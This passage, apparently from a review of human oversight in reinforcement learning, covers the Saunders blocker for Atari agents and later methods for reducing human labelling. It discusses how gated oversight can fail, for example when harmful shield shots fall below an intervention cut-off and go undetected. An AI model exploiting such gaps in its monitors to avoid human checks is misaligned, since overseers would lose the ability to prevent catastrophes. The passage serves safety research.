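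The time people spend labelling therefore depends mostly on when they do it. An untrained agent makes mistakes constantly, so labellers collect examples quickly, while a competent agent makes very few. But the competent agent is the one that reaches the later stages of the game, so labelling early gives poor coverage of those stages. An agent that learns from fewer observations can even increase the labelling time, because it stops making the mistakes sooner.

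If the agent in Space Invaders shot a shield once every 250 observations, the person would have seen about 160 examples in the 40,000 labelled frames, not far from the 120 in Pong. According to an estimate in the conference version, a person would have needed 125 hours to watch all 5 million frames of training. This is consistent with 0.36 seconds per label if the person judged each of the agent's decisions once, so that each label covered four frames of the game. The blocker therefore saved about 97 per cent of the labour.

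The person may also have to do this work only once. In Pong, the same blocker stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to agents with different networks, to a Double DQN agent, and to one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. They did not report a similar test for Space Invaders.

Other games would require far more human time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a large building, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

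### Getting more from each label

Later researchers have tried to reduce all three factors in the formula, mostly in driving simulators and on robots. None of the experiments below used Space Invaders, so we can only infer how they would apply to its shields.

The quickest way to lower ρ is to have the person cause the harm on purpose. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) first train a simulator on recordings of earlier driving. A person plays in it for a few minutes and deliberately does unsafe things, such as driving onto the grass. The person then looks at pairs of short clips, chooses the better clip in each pair and says whether safety was the reason. The program learns a reward from these answers and uses it to plan the car's actions.

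A person could do something similar in Space Invaders with the ordinary emulator, by moving the cannon under each shield and firing. If every second observation were a shield shot, ρ would be 2, and 120 examples would take just over three minutes at the Pong pace. The person could also choose which positions the examples cover. But people may not think of every position that an agent eventually finds, so some examples should still come from the agent's own play.

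In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) apply each human correction to several future steps. They predict where the agent would go if it repeated its action, assume that the person would make the same correction at each step, and train the agent on all of them. If a person blocks a shot while the cannon is moving under a shield, the program could add the next five predicted positions and get six examples from one decision. The assumption fails at the shield's edge, where the next position may be in the open and the shot may be a good one.

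The same three researchers also tried to remove the need for a person to watch constantly. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), Cai, Peng and Zhou train a network to predict when an expert would step in. The expert watches only the first two episodes. The network learns to output −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for agent actions that differ from them. After that, the agent asks for help when its proposed action scores above a cut-off, and it asks less often as its actions come to match the expert's.

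They tested this in a driving simulator and in a small game where the agent has to find its way through four rooms. In the game, the agent reached the goal in 63 per cent of trials after about 400 steps of expert help. An earlier method, which asks for help when the agent is uncertain, managed 42 per cent with 2,000 steps. In the driving simulator, where both methods received about the same amount of help, the success rates were 82 and 58 per cent. However, the experts were trained neural networks, and the paper assumes that they always act correctly, whereas real people tire and make mistakes.

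The cut-off also suits this task poorly, because every undetected shield shot matters. The researchers set it so that about 5 per cent of the agent's recent actions scored above it. If 8 per cent of the actions were shield shots, some would score below the cut-off, and the agent would fire them without asking. Saunders and colleagues had already warned that a program that determines when to call the person must never fail to detect a new kind of catastrophe.

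Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model this problem mathematically. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks therefore accumulate, and a 0.1 per cent risk at each of 1,000 steps leaves a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a mistake altogether. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. If the helper's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often and still be nearly as safe as the helper.

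That positive result also assumes that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. In Space Invaders, a one-pixel shift at a shield's edge can turn a good shot into one that hits the shield. So if similarity is measured by distance on the screen, good advice for one column may be bad for the next. The assumption is more reasonable if the description of the situation also includes whether the barrel is under a shield.

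Some methods let the person correct the agent after the fact. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, worked with ten Atari games. Their labeller reviews short stretches of recorded play and names a better action for a chosen moment. Training then raises the value of that action until it exceeds all the others by a fixed margin. Suppose the network values firing under a shield at 3.0 and moving left at 2.0, the labeller chooses moving left, and the margin is 0.5. The error to reduce is

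(3.0 + 0.5) − 2.0 = 1.5

and it reaches 0 only when moving left is worth at least 0.5 more than firing. The agent also goes on learning from the game's rewards. For screens without a label, the program uses the choice of an earlier copy of the network as a substitute.

The labeller corrected at most 1 per cent of the agent's steps. For a run of 2.5 million steps, that would allow 25,000 corrections, more than half the number of frames that the person labelled in Space Invaders. In a Pong test with real people, an agent given 500 corrections reached an average score of 7.83, compared with −11.26 for an agent that only imitated those corrections. Most of the other tests used trained networks as labellers. The corrections come after the action, so this method can teach an agent to stop shooting its shields but cannot prevent the first shots.

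People also disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions. One overseer might allow a shot at the edge of a shield that another would block. *GAINS* (2026) handles this inconsistency by estimating a range of possible returns for each action, instead of a single average, and choosing actions whose bad outcomes are mildest. It trained agents more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation and on two real robots, with less unsafe exploration. If the blocker must catch every harmful shot, a simpler approach is to have two people label the doubtful frames and block whenever either would.

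In the 2017 procedure, the person leaves once the blocker takes over. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a separate program to decide when to take control from the agent, what to do and when to hand control back, while a person remains available in case it fails. The program keeps learning alongside the agent, so it can adapt to situations missing from the early labels. The 2017 blocker could not adapt this way, but its fixed weights kept it from forgetting what it had learned.
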